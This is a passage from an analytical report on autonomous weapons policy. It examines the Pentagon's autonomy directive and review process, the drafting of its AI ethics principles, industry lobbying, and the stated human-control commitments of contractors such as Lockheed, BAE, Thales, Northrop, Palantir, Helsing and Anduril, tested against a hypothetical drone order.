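BONUS, the artillery shell whose munitions search for armored vehicles by themselves, could count as semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how it is used. The semi-autonomous category includes homing munitions that lock on after launch, if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the sensor's view. If a drone spots six tanks in a field and a gun crew immediately fires at them, the shell is semi-autonomous because the crew chose those tanks, even though nobody decided which one it would hit. If the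 crew instead fires into a valley because tanks often use the road there, nobody has selected a specific group, and the same shell seems to be autonomous. The Pentagon's view that Lockheed's LRASM missile is only semi-autonomous presumably rests on a similar argument about how crews will use it.

A company can't always tell from the hardware which category its product belongs to, because the Pentagon decides based on how it intends to use the weapon.

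### No ban, and no human in the loop

American policy neither forbids weapons that choose their own targets nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe otherwise. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that people inside the department have also misread the directive as a ban.

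US policy requires that a weapon's design leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. American officials wrote in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

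A commander might send twenty armed drones over a stretch of sea for two hours to attack landing craft. If she has read the test results, knows that no civilian ships are in the area, and has set the boundaries, she may well have exercised appropriate judgment, even though nobody approves the individual strikes. When BAE said in 2018 that there should always be a human in the loop for lethal force, it was promising more than the United States, its largest market, requires of its own armed forces.

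Flexibility is defensible because any fixed level of control strict enough for a drone over a city would make a system that shoots down incoming rockets unusable. But an official who wants a weapon can nearly always argue that the level of judgment it allows is appropriate. Liang notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the requirement has lacked a clear definition.

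The engineering requirements around the phrase are more concrete:

- The interface has to show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform.
- Operators need feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The weapon has to finish its engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more input.
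- Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

An inspector could fail a weapon on any of these. However, the directive's glossary says that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission, and the Pentagon decides what is acceptable.

The belief in a human-in-the-loop rule may persist because the directive gives program managers a reason to act as if one existed. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected avoids an additional review by some of the department's most senior officials, so a manager with a tight schedule would probably prefer it.

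### Which weapons need senior review

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that test plans are in place, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If someone substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, mission, environment or set of targets, it must go through the review again.

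A working group supports the officials. Its members must all be federal employees or active-duty service members, so contractors cannot join.

Four kinds of weapon need only the ordinary approvals:

| Exempt from senior review | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A missile locked on to a tank that the crew has picked |
| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, from sudden or massed attack | An active protection system on a tank |
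| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels | A gun that protects a robotic boat from drones |
| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force | A jammer |

The last three exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so a sentry gun that selects human targets by itself would need senior review, even when it defends a base.

The directive's exclusions include cyber weapons, unarmed platforms and mines. An antipersonnel mine fits the definition of an autonomous weapon fairly well, since it attacks whoever steps on it without an operator intervening, but US administrations have dealt with mines in separate policies.

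The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may leave out much of the software that recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Some of Palantir's products might need a review if the directive used that definition. Under the current definition, the review covers the missile, but a program that produces a long list of targets for an officer to approve can go unreviewed.

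The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Outsiders know little about how often the review happens. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Perhaps none had needed to, given the exemptions. After the revision, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not say which weapons, if any, were under review.

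Critics and defenders of the directive agree on much of what it does and differ mainly over whether a careful procedure is enough. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, confirmed that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. Experts told the outlet that the revision made autonomous weapons easier to develop by clarifying the path to approval. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said it was "not a policy of self-restraint". Horowitz considered the directive a responsible way to bring autonomy into weapons, while Human Rights Watch called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

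The directive does not rule out any product for contractors. It binds only the department's own organizations, so a contractor cannot breach it. The department's internal checks are real, and it may refuse to buy a badly supervised weapon, but the company that built the weapon faces no penalty under the directive.

### Changes since 2023

The directive has been easy to change, at least legally. A May 2017 amendment only updated titles and references, according to the summary in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and the first substantial revision came in January 2023. That version was still in force in the summer of 2026, but by then President Trump had ordered another revision.

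On June 5, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. No new text had surfaced by the September 3 deadline. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, worried that a hurried rewrite would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to use their judgment. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to civilian harm. He warned that if an autonomous weapon killed an ally's civilians, the ally might close its bases to American forces, and that an enemy could try to trigger such an accident on purpose.

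An annual review makes sense for a technology that changes so fast, but it also gives contractors a yearly chance to lobby for a looser definition.

Congress has mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days about any change to the directive, report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of waivers. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the review process into law. Liang reports that it would also require a way for operators to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon office that would check the testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House committee's version was less specific and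 deferred more to the Pentagon.

If the Senate's language became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop these safeguards on its own. That would be the largest change to the policy since 2012. However, the draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it bans only autonomous decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons.

### The five principles

The Pentagon's AI principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers that Carter, by then defense secretary, set up in 2016 to bring in ideas from the technology industry. In 2018 the department asked the board to propose ethical principles for military AI. The board voted on its recommendations on October 31, 2019, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them, with edits, in a memorandum dated February 21, 2020.

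Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board when it drafted AI ethics principles for the military. He was still an adviser to Google's parent company, Alphabet, during most of the work, and he invested in Rebellion Defense, a start-up founded in 2019 to sell AI software to the military. Another member, Milo Medin, was a vice president at Google, which had supplied the Pentagon with AI for analyzing drone footage. Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, was a director of Microsoft, which won a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion six days before the board voted on the principles. Michael McQuade, who led the work on the principles, had moved to Carnegie Mellon University from United Technologies, an engine maker that soon merged with Raytheon.

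Other members, including the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the biographer Walter Isaacson and the retired admiral William McRaven, had no such obvious stake. Federal conflict-of-interest rules applied to the board's members, and the board could only make recommendations.

The board also listened to people outside industry. It held public sessions at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, accepted written comments from the public, and consulted more than a hundred experts, including human rights lawyers, arms control advocates, engineers and military officers. Heather Roff, a researcher who had written critically about autonomous weapons, helped draft the supporting paper. This process was more open than the Pentagon's usual policymaking, and far more open than the drafting of the Defense Industry Initiative, whose members wrote their own principles.

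The 2023 directive reprints the five principles as adopted and applies them to AI in weapons. In practical terms they ask roughly this of an engineer:

| Principle | The department's commitment | What an engineer has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible | Staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for AI | Build in points where an identifiable person decides, and log the decision |
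| Equitable | Deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Measure errors separately for the different people, places and vehicles the system will meet |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods and data are open to audit | Keep records of training data, model versions and design choices that a stranger could follow |
| Reliable | Explicit, well-defined uses, with testing across the whole life cycle | Write down what the system is for, test it for that, and test again after updates |
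| Governable | The ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate | Make the system recognize when something is going wrong, and give operators an off switch that works |

For the second principle, the board chose "equitable" over "fair" because soldiers don't want fights to be fair. A targeting system is supposed to treat enemy tanks differently from other vehicles, so engineers have to look for unintended bias, such as when a classifier trained on desert images misclassifies a snow-covered tractor as a tank.

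None of the principles forbids a type of weapon, and most would be good practice for any large software system. The last one comes closest to restricting design. A drone that nobody can recall after launch would seem to fail it, unless the department decided that a self-destruct timer was enough.

The principles are also not specific enough to test a product against. Three years after the department adopted them, the 2023 directive still required two Pentagon offices to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing them. Several contractors have promised to follow the principles, but without such requirements an auditor would find it hard to check whether they do.

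### What officials changed

The board clearly influenced the adopted text, which keeps the draft's five headings in the same order and much of its wording. The differences are small, and most of them loosen the text.

The draft said that people should remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI systems, but the adopted version leaves out outcomes. The draft said the department should "avoid" unintended bias that would harm people, while the final text says "minimize" and doesn't mention harm to people. In the last principle, the board wanted systems that could avoid "unintended harm or disruption" and that either a person or the software could shut down. Officials changed "unintended harm or disruption" to "unintended consequences" and dropped the reference to human or automated shutdown.

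The government softened the rules, whereas one would expect the board to have done so if technology companies had captured the process to weaken them. The government may have wanted softer rules because it was taking on the obligation. A principle on outcomes would burden the Pentagon much more than Microsoft.

The board's central phrase, "appropriate levels of judgment" in the first principle, also came from the government. It echoes the 2012 directive, which the board treated as settled policy. The principles were therefore never likely to contain a ban or a stricter test of human control. Officials had left both out of the directive seven years earlier, so the omission can't simply be blamed on the board's membership.

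Still, a board with different members might have pushed for stricter principles. Nobody on it represented people who live where the weapons would be used, and its consultations gave them no vote. Schmidt and several colleagues had a commercial interest in the Pentagon buying more AI, and the principles they produced make those purchases easier to justify. That their interests influenced the principles is an inference. The documents show that the board supplied the wording, but not that any member shaped it to suit a company.

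### Palantir in London, Anduril in Washington

Companies also spoke to legislators directly. In 2023 the UK House of Lords appointed a committee on AI in weapon systems, and Palantir was among those that gave evidence. Palantir had a stake in the definition of an autonomous weapon, because its software helps armies find and prioritize targets, and a broad definition could have covered some of it.

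The committee reported in December 2023. It recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and make sure that people keep control of them. The government declined to adopt an official definition. Ministers had long resisted one, so lobbying is not needed to explain the refusal, although it suited any company whose products are borderline cases. The committee made its recommendation after hearing from Palantir, so if Palantir argued against a definition, it did not persuade the committee.

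The timing also makes Palantir a less likely source of Britain's language on human control. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the Defence Ministry's policy as "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry published that policy in June 2022, before the committee existed. Its rulebook for military AI, from November 2024, uses "appropriate human oversight", and Palantir could in principle have influenced that text. But NATO had adopted "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in October 2021, in principles that closely resemble the Pentagon's, so British officials could have arrived at the word "appropriate" without a contractor's suggestion.

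Anduril made a more specific request in a December 2023 statement to the US Senate for a closed forum on AI and national security. It asked for rules on how the military uses autonomous weapons rather than on their development. Schmidt also took part in the forum.

There is a reasonable case for regulating the use of autonomous weapons rather than their development. The same drone may be safe over open water and reckless in a crowded city, so a rule about where and how to use it targets the danger more precisely than a rule about building it. A ban on development would also leave American forces without a weapon that an enemy might have. But a soldier can't use a safeguard that the manufacturer left out. If a drone can't reliably recognize that it has left its assigned area, a rule on use will come too late, because the problem was easiest to fix during design. Regulating use instead of development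 also shifts the obligation from Anduril to its customer.

On paper, the directive that had taken effect eleven months earlier was stricter than Anduril wanted. It covers design and development as well as use, and it requires senior approval before formal development begins. In practice, it already provided much of what Anduril had asked for. Formal development starts only after a preliminary design review, and the directive doesn't cover science and technology work, according to Horowitz's explanation as reported by Breaking Defense. A weapon that the Pentagon develops and then fields needs a second senior approval before fielding. Anduril often develops products with its own money and offers them finished, and a weapon bought that way may need only the second approval.

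The bill a Senate committee approved in June 2026 did not adopt Anduril's distinction. It would put the existing review into law, including the stage before development. The president's order to rewrite the directive could still produce what Anduril wanted, but a matching text alone would not show that the company was responsible, since the administration had its own reasons to speed up the adoption of AI.

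### European expert groups

The European Union has little authority over its members' weapons, and its AI Act of 2024 excludes military systems. Companies nevertheless helped write the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to draft them, including employees of Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch, and one from Airbus, which makes military aircraft.

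Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons. He wrote in 2019 that the chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that many industry representatives then insisted on deleting the phrase "red lines". The guidelines published that April list autonomous weapons among "critical concerns".

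Metzinger was on the losing side and was angry about it, but his account is unusually direct evidence because he took part in the discussions and identifies the words that were removed. The industry members got a softer heading, but the effect on weapons was modest. The guidelines still support the European Parliament's 2018 resolution calling for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, although the group had no power to impose one.

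Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, argued in *Constructing Expertise* (2023) that such groups regulate military AI indirectly. In their account, the EU treats people from technology companies as the experts, and those people's ideas about civilian AI then shape what officials regard as normal and acceptable in weapons. This is plausible but hard to prove, because influence through shared assumptions would leave no record of a request or amendment.

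The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on military equipment, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defense in 2025, with contributions from ministries, industry and researchers. The expert group had used the term "trustworthy AI" in 2019. The civilian vocabulary did reach the military, as Bode and Huelss expected, but we can't tell from the shared term which contributors wanted it or whether it has changed any weapon.

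## Contractors' own AI principles, 2018 to 2026

The Pentagon wrote its five AI principles for its own staff. Some suppliers have since adopted them, and others have made their own statements about human control over weapons, often in reply to a journalist or a campaigner. Few companies explain what their statement would stop them from selling, so a reader has to check each clause against a real product.

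### Lockheed Martin adopts its customer's principles

Lockheed Martin commits itself to the five headings of the Pentagon's AI principles, in the same order. Its chief technology officer, Steve Walker, said the company was proud to be one of the first to adopt them. He said this in *The defense sector is getting a speed boost from AI, experts say*, a question-and-answer article that Lockheed Martin sponsored on the news site Axios.

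If a contractor and the Pentagon mean the same thing by "traceable", they can agree early on which records to keep. But the Pentagon's principles describe how an armed force should behave, and Lockheed's staff don't fire the missiles. To apply the principles to its own work, a manufacturer would have to restate them, for example as a duty to show the operator what the missile is about to attack. Lockheed publicly lists the five words without restating them for a manufacturer.

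The details of Lockheed Martin's AI principles are in an internal policy, Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence, which the company's *Human Rights* page lists by title. According to that page, US law and policy guide the company's checks on foreign sales and on how foreign customers use its products. Lockheed's position on both is much like that of General Dynamics, which regards them as matters for governments.

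Lockheed also has an Artificial Intelligence Ethics Advisory Committee, which includes representatives of all the company's business areas and works under an executive steering committee for AI. The advisory committee's remit covers the design, development, deployment and internal use of AI. Two senior vice presidents, one for engineering and one for ethics, periodically review performance and have the highest responsibility for the ethical use of AI. According to Lockheed Martin's *Sustainability Governance*, the ethics vice president reports to the chief executive and regularly updates a committee of the board.

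Lockheed doesn't name the committee's members, mention any from outside the company, or give an example of a project that the committee changed or stopped. The committee may have stopped several. People from the business areas know the products and can raise a problem before anyone has spent much money, which leaves little to announce. But they also work for the units that need the sales. Lockheed has published none of the committee's decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether their product knowledge or their interest in sales matters more.

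There is slightly more evidence of activity elsewhere in Lockheed. Every two years, the company surveys about 800 of its experts on compliance risks. In 2022 they identified the use of AI as a new risk, and Lockheed responded by adding AI ethics to its code of conduct and developing a training program. Contractors have used codes of conduct and training against mischarging since the 1980s. Lockheed also ties some executive pay to sustainability results, and its examples include data protection and product safety but not AI ethics.

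Its one measurable AI goal is to bring every new project into the AI Factory, a common platform for training and deploying models. This should help with traceability, since a shared platform makes it easier to track data and versions, but it does not affect what a weapon may attack.

Walker came closest to stating a limit when he said that he did not envision machines making decisions on their own, "at least in our country". This is a forecast and does not commit Lockheed to anything. He was probably thinking of America's adversaries, but Lockheed also has foreign customers. Some of Lockheed's engineering fits the forecast. In an experiment called Have Raider, which Slijper describes, an F-16 stood in for an uncrewed aircraft, and its operator could choose how much control to give the system. Even with the most control, the system planned the mission and then requested clearance.

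A contractor that adopts its customer's principles has no minimum standard of its own if the customer loosens them. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January 2026 Pentagon memo on speeding up AI adoption apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgment over force. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still contained that requirement in the summer. Nothing Lockheed has published commits it to keep the older standard if the Pentagon abandons it.

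### BAE Systems goes from "in the loop" to "input"

BAE made its strongest statement in 2018, when it told the campaign group Facing Finance in a letter that there should always be a human in the loop for "key decisions, including the use of lethal force". Its chairman, Roger Carr, had already called autonomous weapons "very dangerous" and "fundamentally wrong".

When PAX surveyed arms makers in 2019, BAE replied that it was not developing or making lethal autonomous weapons, and that it supported "our customers' view" that the use of force needs "human input". Slijper noted that "input" suggests a more distant role than "control". For example, a commander who types in a search area has given input, even if the weapon does everything else.

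Two other changes matter as much. In 2019 BAE dropped the word "always" and attributed to its customers a view it had presented as its own in 2018. If a customer changed its mind, BAE's position would presumably change too.

A third text, BAE's "Human +" vision of how people and machines should work together, is looser still in one respect. It says humans must remain in control and should take "the big strategic decisions". Whether to hit a particular truck isn't a big strategic decision, so a generous reading could allow software to make that choice.

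This doesn't prove that BAE deliberately weakened its position. Different people may have drafted the replies, and companies word their answers more cautiously in a survey that asks for formal policy than in a letter. But none of these texts is a contract term or a board policy, and BAE could replace one with another without telling anyone.

BAE's engineering record is also mixed. Its experimental combat drone, Taranis, was to fly to a chosen area, identify a target and send the data back to an operator, who would verify the target and approve the attack, so there would be a human in the loop in the ordinary sense. Yet The Times reported in 2016 that the company was assuming customers might one day require an autonomous strike capability.

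### Thales and the stricter European texts

Patrice Caine, chief executive of the French prime contractor Thales, told journalists in Montreal in January 2019 that "it's not that difficult to say no to killer robots". Few heads of large arms companies have been so blunt. When PAX asked Thales for its policy later that year, the company replied with a slogan, TrUE AI, short for transparent, understandable and ethical AI in which "humans always remain in control". Thales was also preparing an ethics charter, planned to train its developers in ethics, and had talked of an internal council to monitor decisions on AI.

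Caine didn't define "killer robot", and the slogan "Humans always remain in control" covers every kind of AI that Thales makes, including civilian AI. Thales had also told Amnesty International that it has no control over its equipment after delivery. The slogan can therefore only be a promise about design, and it would be much more useful if Thales said which designs it rules out.

Smaller European firms were more specific. The main board of the British company QinetiQ approved a policy against developing any system capable of firing a weapon without human intervention. The word "capable" means the policy covers what a system can do, regardless of how a customer promises to use it. Only trained military personnel may decide on targets and firing when a QinetiQ ground robot carries a weapon.

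Arquus, a French maker of armored vehicles then owned by Volvo, told PAX that a weapon should never open fire autonomously. Milrem, an Estonian firm that builds a tracked robot called THeMIS, replied that people should always keep control over weapons and that its own autonomy work concerned only driving. The Italian prime contractor Leonardo was more permissive, accepting human-on-the-loop systems as well as human-in-the-loop ones. In an on-the-loop system, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can abort. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI*, compare the distinction between the two with the Pentagon's own categories. Leonardo also promised to respect the laws of war, which it was already required to do.

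In early 2019 the BDI, the main association of German industry, went further than any of these companies. It argued that machines must not make the final decision to use a weapon against people, and asked the German government to push for a binding ban. A ban would put a scrupulous company at less of a disadvantage than a private promise would, because its competitors would have to obey it too.

### Northrop Grumman, RTX and General Dynamics

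Northrop Grumman was the only American company to answer PAX. It wrote that it was not developing weapons that could select and attack targets "without meaningful human control" and that it had no policy specifically covering the area. It referred PAX to its human rights policy, which does not list autonomous weapons among its exclusions. The answer described Northrop's work in 2019, made no commitment about later years, and left Northrop to interpret "meaningful".

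RTX, the parent of Raytheon, relies on general commitments to ethical conduct and human rights. Neither Raytheon nor General Dynamics answered the PAX survey. General Dynamics holds that governments should choose the weapons and their uses, which gives it no reason to publish limits of its own. That view is at least clear, because a buyer knows that General Dynamics will follow the government's decision. By contrast, it is hard to know what Northrop would do if it considered a weapon meaningfully controlled but a customer's own lawyers did not.

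### Palantir, Helsing and Anduril

As the neo-primes have grown, industry leaders have taken a larger part in making policy on buying, testing and overseeing technology they profit from, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI*.

Palantir publishes AI ethics principles and has a team of engineers who work on privacy and civil liberties. The principles cover building and using software responsibly, but they don't exclude any kind of military work. Palantir's clearest restriction is its refusal to sell to the Chinese Communist Party, which it stated to investors when it listed its shares in 2020. Giving up those sales was easy for Palantir because its most important customers are the US military and intelligence agencies.

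Helsing, a German start-up founded in 2021, has a broader rule of the same sort, to sell only to democracies. The rule excludes some rich buyers, including the Gulf monarchies that have bought so much from the prime contractors, so it probably costs the company some sales. But Helsing decides which countries count as democracies, and a democracy can misuse a weapon. The company began with software and in 2024 announced its own attack drone, the HX-2, promising a human operator "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. This is weaker than BAE's 2018 promise, because an operator on the loop doesn't have to approve anything.

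Anduril has no standalone AI ethics policy. It relies on the law and the Pentagon's rules, and it has asked the Senate to regulate the use of autonomous weapons more than their development. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, defends such weapons by comparing them with land mines, which can't tell a tank from a school bus. Carrer and colleagues think comparisons with older weapons serve mainly to calm the public. A mine reacts to pressure, while newer systems determine whom to strike, where and when. A drone that recognizes tanks may well kill fewer civilians than a minefield would, but it may also be used in places where nobody would have laid mines.

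| Firm | Text | What it forbids | Who checks | What has changed since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lockheed Martin | The Pentagon's five principles and an internal AI policy | No type of product in the public text | An internal committee and two senior vice presidents | AI ethics added to the code of conduct after a 2022 risk survey |
| BAE Systems | 2018 letter on a human in the loop | Read literally, weapons that choose their own targets | No checker named | "Human input" replaced it in 2019 |
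| Thales | 2019 remark on killer robots, and TrUE AI | "Killer robots", with no definition | An internal council, under discussion in 2019 | An ethics charter, in preparation in 2019 |
| Northrop Grumman | 2019 answer to PAX, and a human rights policy | No type of autonomous weapon | For human rights, a board committee and a working group | Introduced the Lumberjack attack drone in 2025 |
| RTX | General commitments on ethics and human rights | No type of autonomous weapon | The company, with outside monitors after its 2024 settlements | The monitors deal with matters such as pricing, bribery and exports |
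| General Dynamics | Weapon choices belong to governments | Nothing the government allows | The government | Answered neither Amnesty in 2018 nor PAX in 2019 |
| Palantir | AI ethics principles and a statement on China | Sales to the Chinese Communist Party | Its own privacy and civil liberties staff | The US Army now uses its software to identify targets |
| Helsing | Sales only to democracies, with a human in or on the loop | Undemocratic customers | The company | Moved from software into attack drones |
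| Anduril | No standalone policy | Nothing beyond the law | The Pentagon's review of weapons it buys | Asked the Senate in 2023 to regulate use |
| QinetiQ | Board-approved policy on unmanned systems | Any system able to fire without human intervention | Ethics committee and board | Best-practice rating from PAX in 2019 |

In the table, Palantir and Helsing restrict who may buy, while QinetiQ and, in 2018, BAE restricted how the weapon works. Outsiders can check a limit on customers much more easily, because a sale to a dictatorship tends to become public and the workings of a missile seeker usually don't.

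### Selling a Lumberjack

Northrop Grumman introduced Lumberjack, a cheap one-way attack drone, in 2025. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Northrop Grumman Lumberjack Drone Proposes a Path to Cutting Long-Range Munition Costs* gives it a range of several hundred miles, or two hours of circling over a battlefield, with a payload about the weight of a 250-pound-class bomb. It can release several smaller munitions or carry electronic warfare equipment, such as a jammer. Customers can launch it from the air, ground or sea, according to Northrop Grumman's datasheet, *Lumberjack* (2025).

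Accounts differ on who controls the drone. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that it operates fully autonomously, but that a customer can keep a person in the loop through a two-way datalink. Barone (2025), in *Defence innovation*, describes "human-on-the-loop positive control" and says that AI software from Palantir runs both on the drone and on computers it connects to.

DefenseScoop's *Army tests autonomous strike drone featuring AI-enabled targeting capabilities* (2026) describes an exercise in which the US Army's 101st Airborne Division tried Northrop Grumman's Lumberjack drone. The drone released dummy six-pound Hatchet munitions in simulated strikes. A Palantir program automatically identified targets and suggested actions to the soldiers, who ran the mission from a ground station. Yet a photo caption credited to Northrop in UAS Vision's *Northrop Grumman Demos Lumberjack to US Army*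 refers to "a fully autonomous mission".

That phrase may refer only to flying. *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports the flight itself as the achievement of a larger Northrop combat drone. Public descriptions therefore don't settle whether Lumberjack may choose a target by itself, and the answer may depend on the software a customer orders.

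Suppose an army orders 200 Lumberjacks to search an area for mobile missile launchers and attack any they find without asking anyone. It would have a sound reason, because the enemy jams radio signals and a drone that has to wait for permission may never get it. Such an order is also plausible. An unnamed branch of the US military is preparing to test several Lumberjacks that navigate by magnetic sensing, according to Shephard's *US military plans multi-UAV trials with Northrop Grumman quantum-navigated Lumberjack*. Magnetic navigation is useful where GPS doesn't work, and an enemy that can jam GPS will often try to jam the datalink too.

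Now apply the Pentagon's five principles to the order.

The order meets the "responsible" principle. A named officer decides to launch, sets the boundaries and the type of target, and answers for the result. Northrop has to make the drone log those settings.

The equitable principle requires Northrop to find out whether the software makes more mistakes with some vehicles or landscapes than with others, and to reduce any unintended bias. That means more test flights and training images, but the order still passes.

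Traceability means that someone must be able to reconstruct why the drone attacked. This is harder than usual because Northrop builds the aircraft and Palantir supplies much of the software, so the two companies have to keep matching records. That is a drawback, but not a reason to refuse.

The *Reliable* principle calls for explicit, well-defined uses and testing within them. Northrop sells Lumberjack on its ability to "adapt across diverse missions and payloads", so it would have to define this use separately and test it. But the principle doesn't specify how well the system must perform. If the software spotted a launcher 95 percent of the time and mistook a civilian truck for one once in 200, then in a district with three launchers and 300 trucks, the drones would on average pick out about three launchers and one or two trucks. Testing would reveal these error rates, and the customer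 would then decide whether they were acceptable.

The "governable" principle is the only one that might stop the sale. It requires that operators be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but a jammed drone can't receive their commands. Northrop could add an automatic cutoff that makes the drone crash harmlessly if it leaves its area, runs past its time limit or detects a fault. The customer, which asked for the drone, would judge whether that satisfies the principle.

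So the five principles would make the product better, slower to deliver and more expensive, but Northrop could still sell it. If the customer were the US military, the department would probably also have to put the order through its senior review, since no person would have selected the particular launchers.

BAE's 2018 statement gives a different answer to the same order. No person approves the use of lethal force against each launcher, so a company that followed the statement literally would have to refuse, or sell the drone with the autonomous mode removed. Changing the order changes the answers:

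| What the customer orders | Five principles | BAE, 2018 | BAE, 2019 | QinetiQ's policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A jammer, with no munitions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A person approves every strike, and no other mode exists | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A person approves every strike, with an autonomous mode installed but switched off | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
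| A person watches and can abort | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| The drone attacks without contact | Allowed with a working cutoff | Blocked | Probably allowed | Blocked |

Some of these entries are arguable. For example, BAE wrote that there "should" be a human in the loop, which a sales department could treat as an opinion rather than a rule for itself. Still, BAE would lose the two most autonomous orders under the 2018 wording and probably none under the 2019 wording.

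The middle row is the most interesting commercially, because a customer can buy a drone with a person in the loop and change the setting later, perhaps in the middle of a war, when the manufacturer has no say. BAE's 2018 sentence concerns decisions, so it doesn't cover this case, but QinetiQ's rule on the machine's abilities does. QinetiQ's rule would also lose more sales, since the company would have to turn away even a cautious customer who only wanted the option of changing the setting.

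It is unclear whether the jammed drone is consistent with what Northrop told PAX in 2019. If the officer's choice of area, time and target type amounts to meaningful human control, Northrop's answer is still accurate. Otherwise, Northrop would be selling something it had said six years earlier that it was not developing, though it would not have broken a promise.

### BAE's sentence and the Brimstone missile

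BAE could reply that its 2018 sentence never meant anything so strict, and point to Brimstone, a British anti-armor missile made by MBDA, a joint venture of Airbus, BAE and Leonardo. Its crew can assign it an area to search for targets of a preset type. In 2017 SIPRI called the dual-mode version the only guided munition in service that selected its own targets, and said that it operated in full autonomy after launch and had no human-in-the-loop mode. Slijper quotes both judgments a few pages before BAE's assurance about the human in the loop.

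There is a good defense of this seeming contradiction. "Dual mode" means that the missile can also home in on the reflection of a laser that someone points at a particular target. A crew can use the laser when civilians or friendly troops are nearby, and keep the radar mode for something like a column of tanks in open country. In both cases a trained person with some idea of what is in the area decides to fire, and the missile is in the air for a short time. Artillery officers are likewise considered to be in control of their fire, even though nobody can approve a shell's target again once it is in the air.

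PAX partly agrees. Its campaigner Beenes conceded that Brimstone and similar weapons are under human control for now, but objected that the technology was designed to keep people out. BAE can also argue that it only shares ownership of MBDA, and that Taranis, the aircraft it led, was designed to send each target back to a person. On this account, BAE has been consistent all along because a human makes the key decision, which is the decision to fire.

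The same reading would also permit the 200 Lumberjacks, because somebody decides to launch them. If that decision is enough, nearly every weapon ever built has a human in the loop, including all those that campaigners want to ban, and BAE's sentence rules out only a machine that attacks without any human having decided to launch it.

A middle reading of BAE's sentence would require the person firing to know enough about the area to be fairly sure that every match is a legitimate target. Brimstone would meet this requirement against the tank column but not over a busy road junction. The Lumberjack order would not meet it whenever the area is large enough, or the wait long enough, for a school bus to arrive. This is probably the best reading, and it is close to how the Pentagon decides whether a homing weapon is semi-autonomous. But it turns BAE's sentence into a rule about how soldiers use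 a weapon, which BAE can't enforce after delivery.

Milrem has a similar difficulty. Its driving software can't select a target, and the company says it chooses only partners that share its values. But in 2019 MBDA unveiled a plan to mount six Brimstone missiles on Milrem's THeMIS robot. The missiles could have searched for their own targets, though the vehicle would still have complied with Milrem's principle.

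### What PAX found in 2019 and 2026

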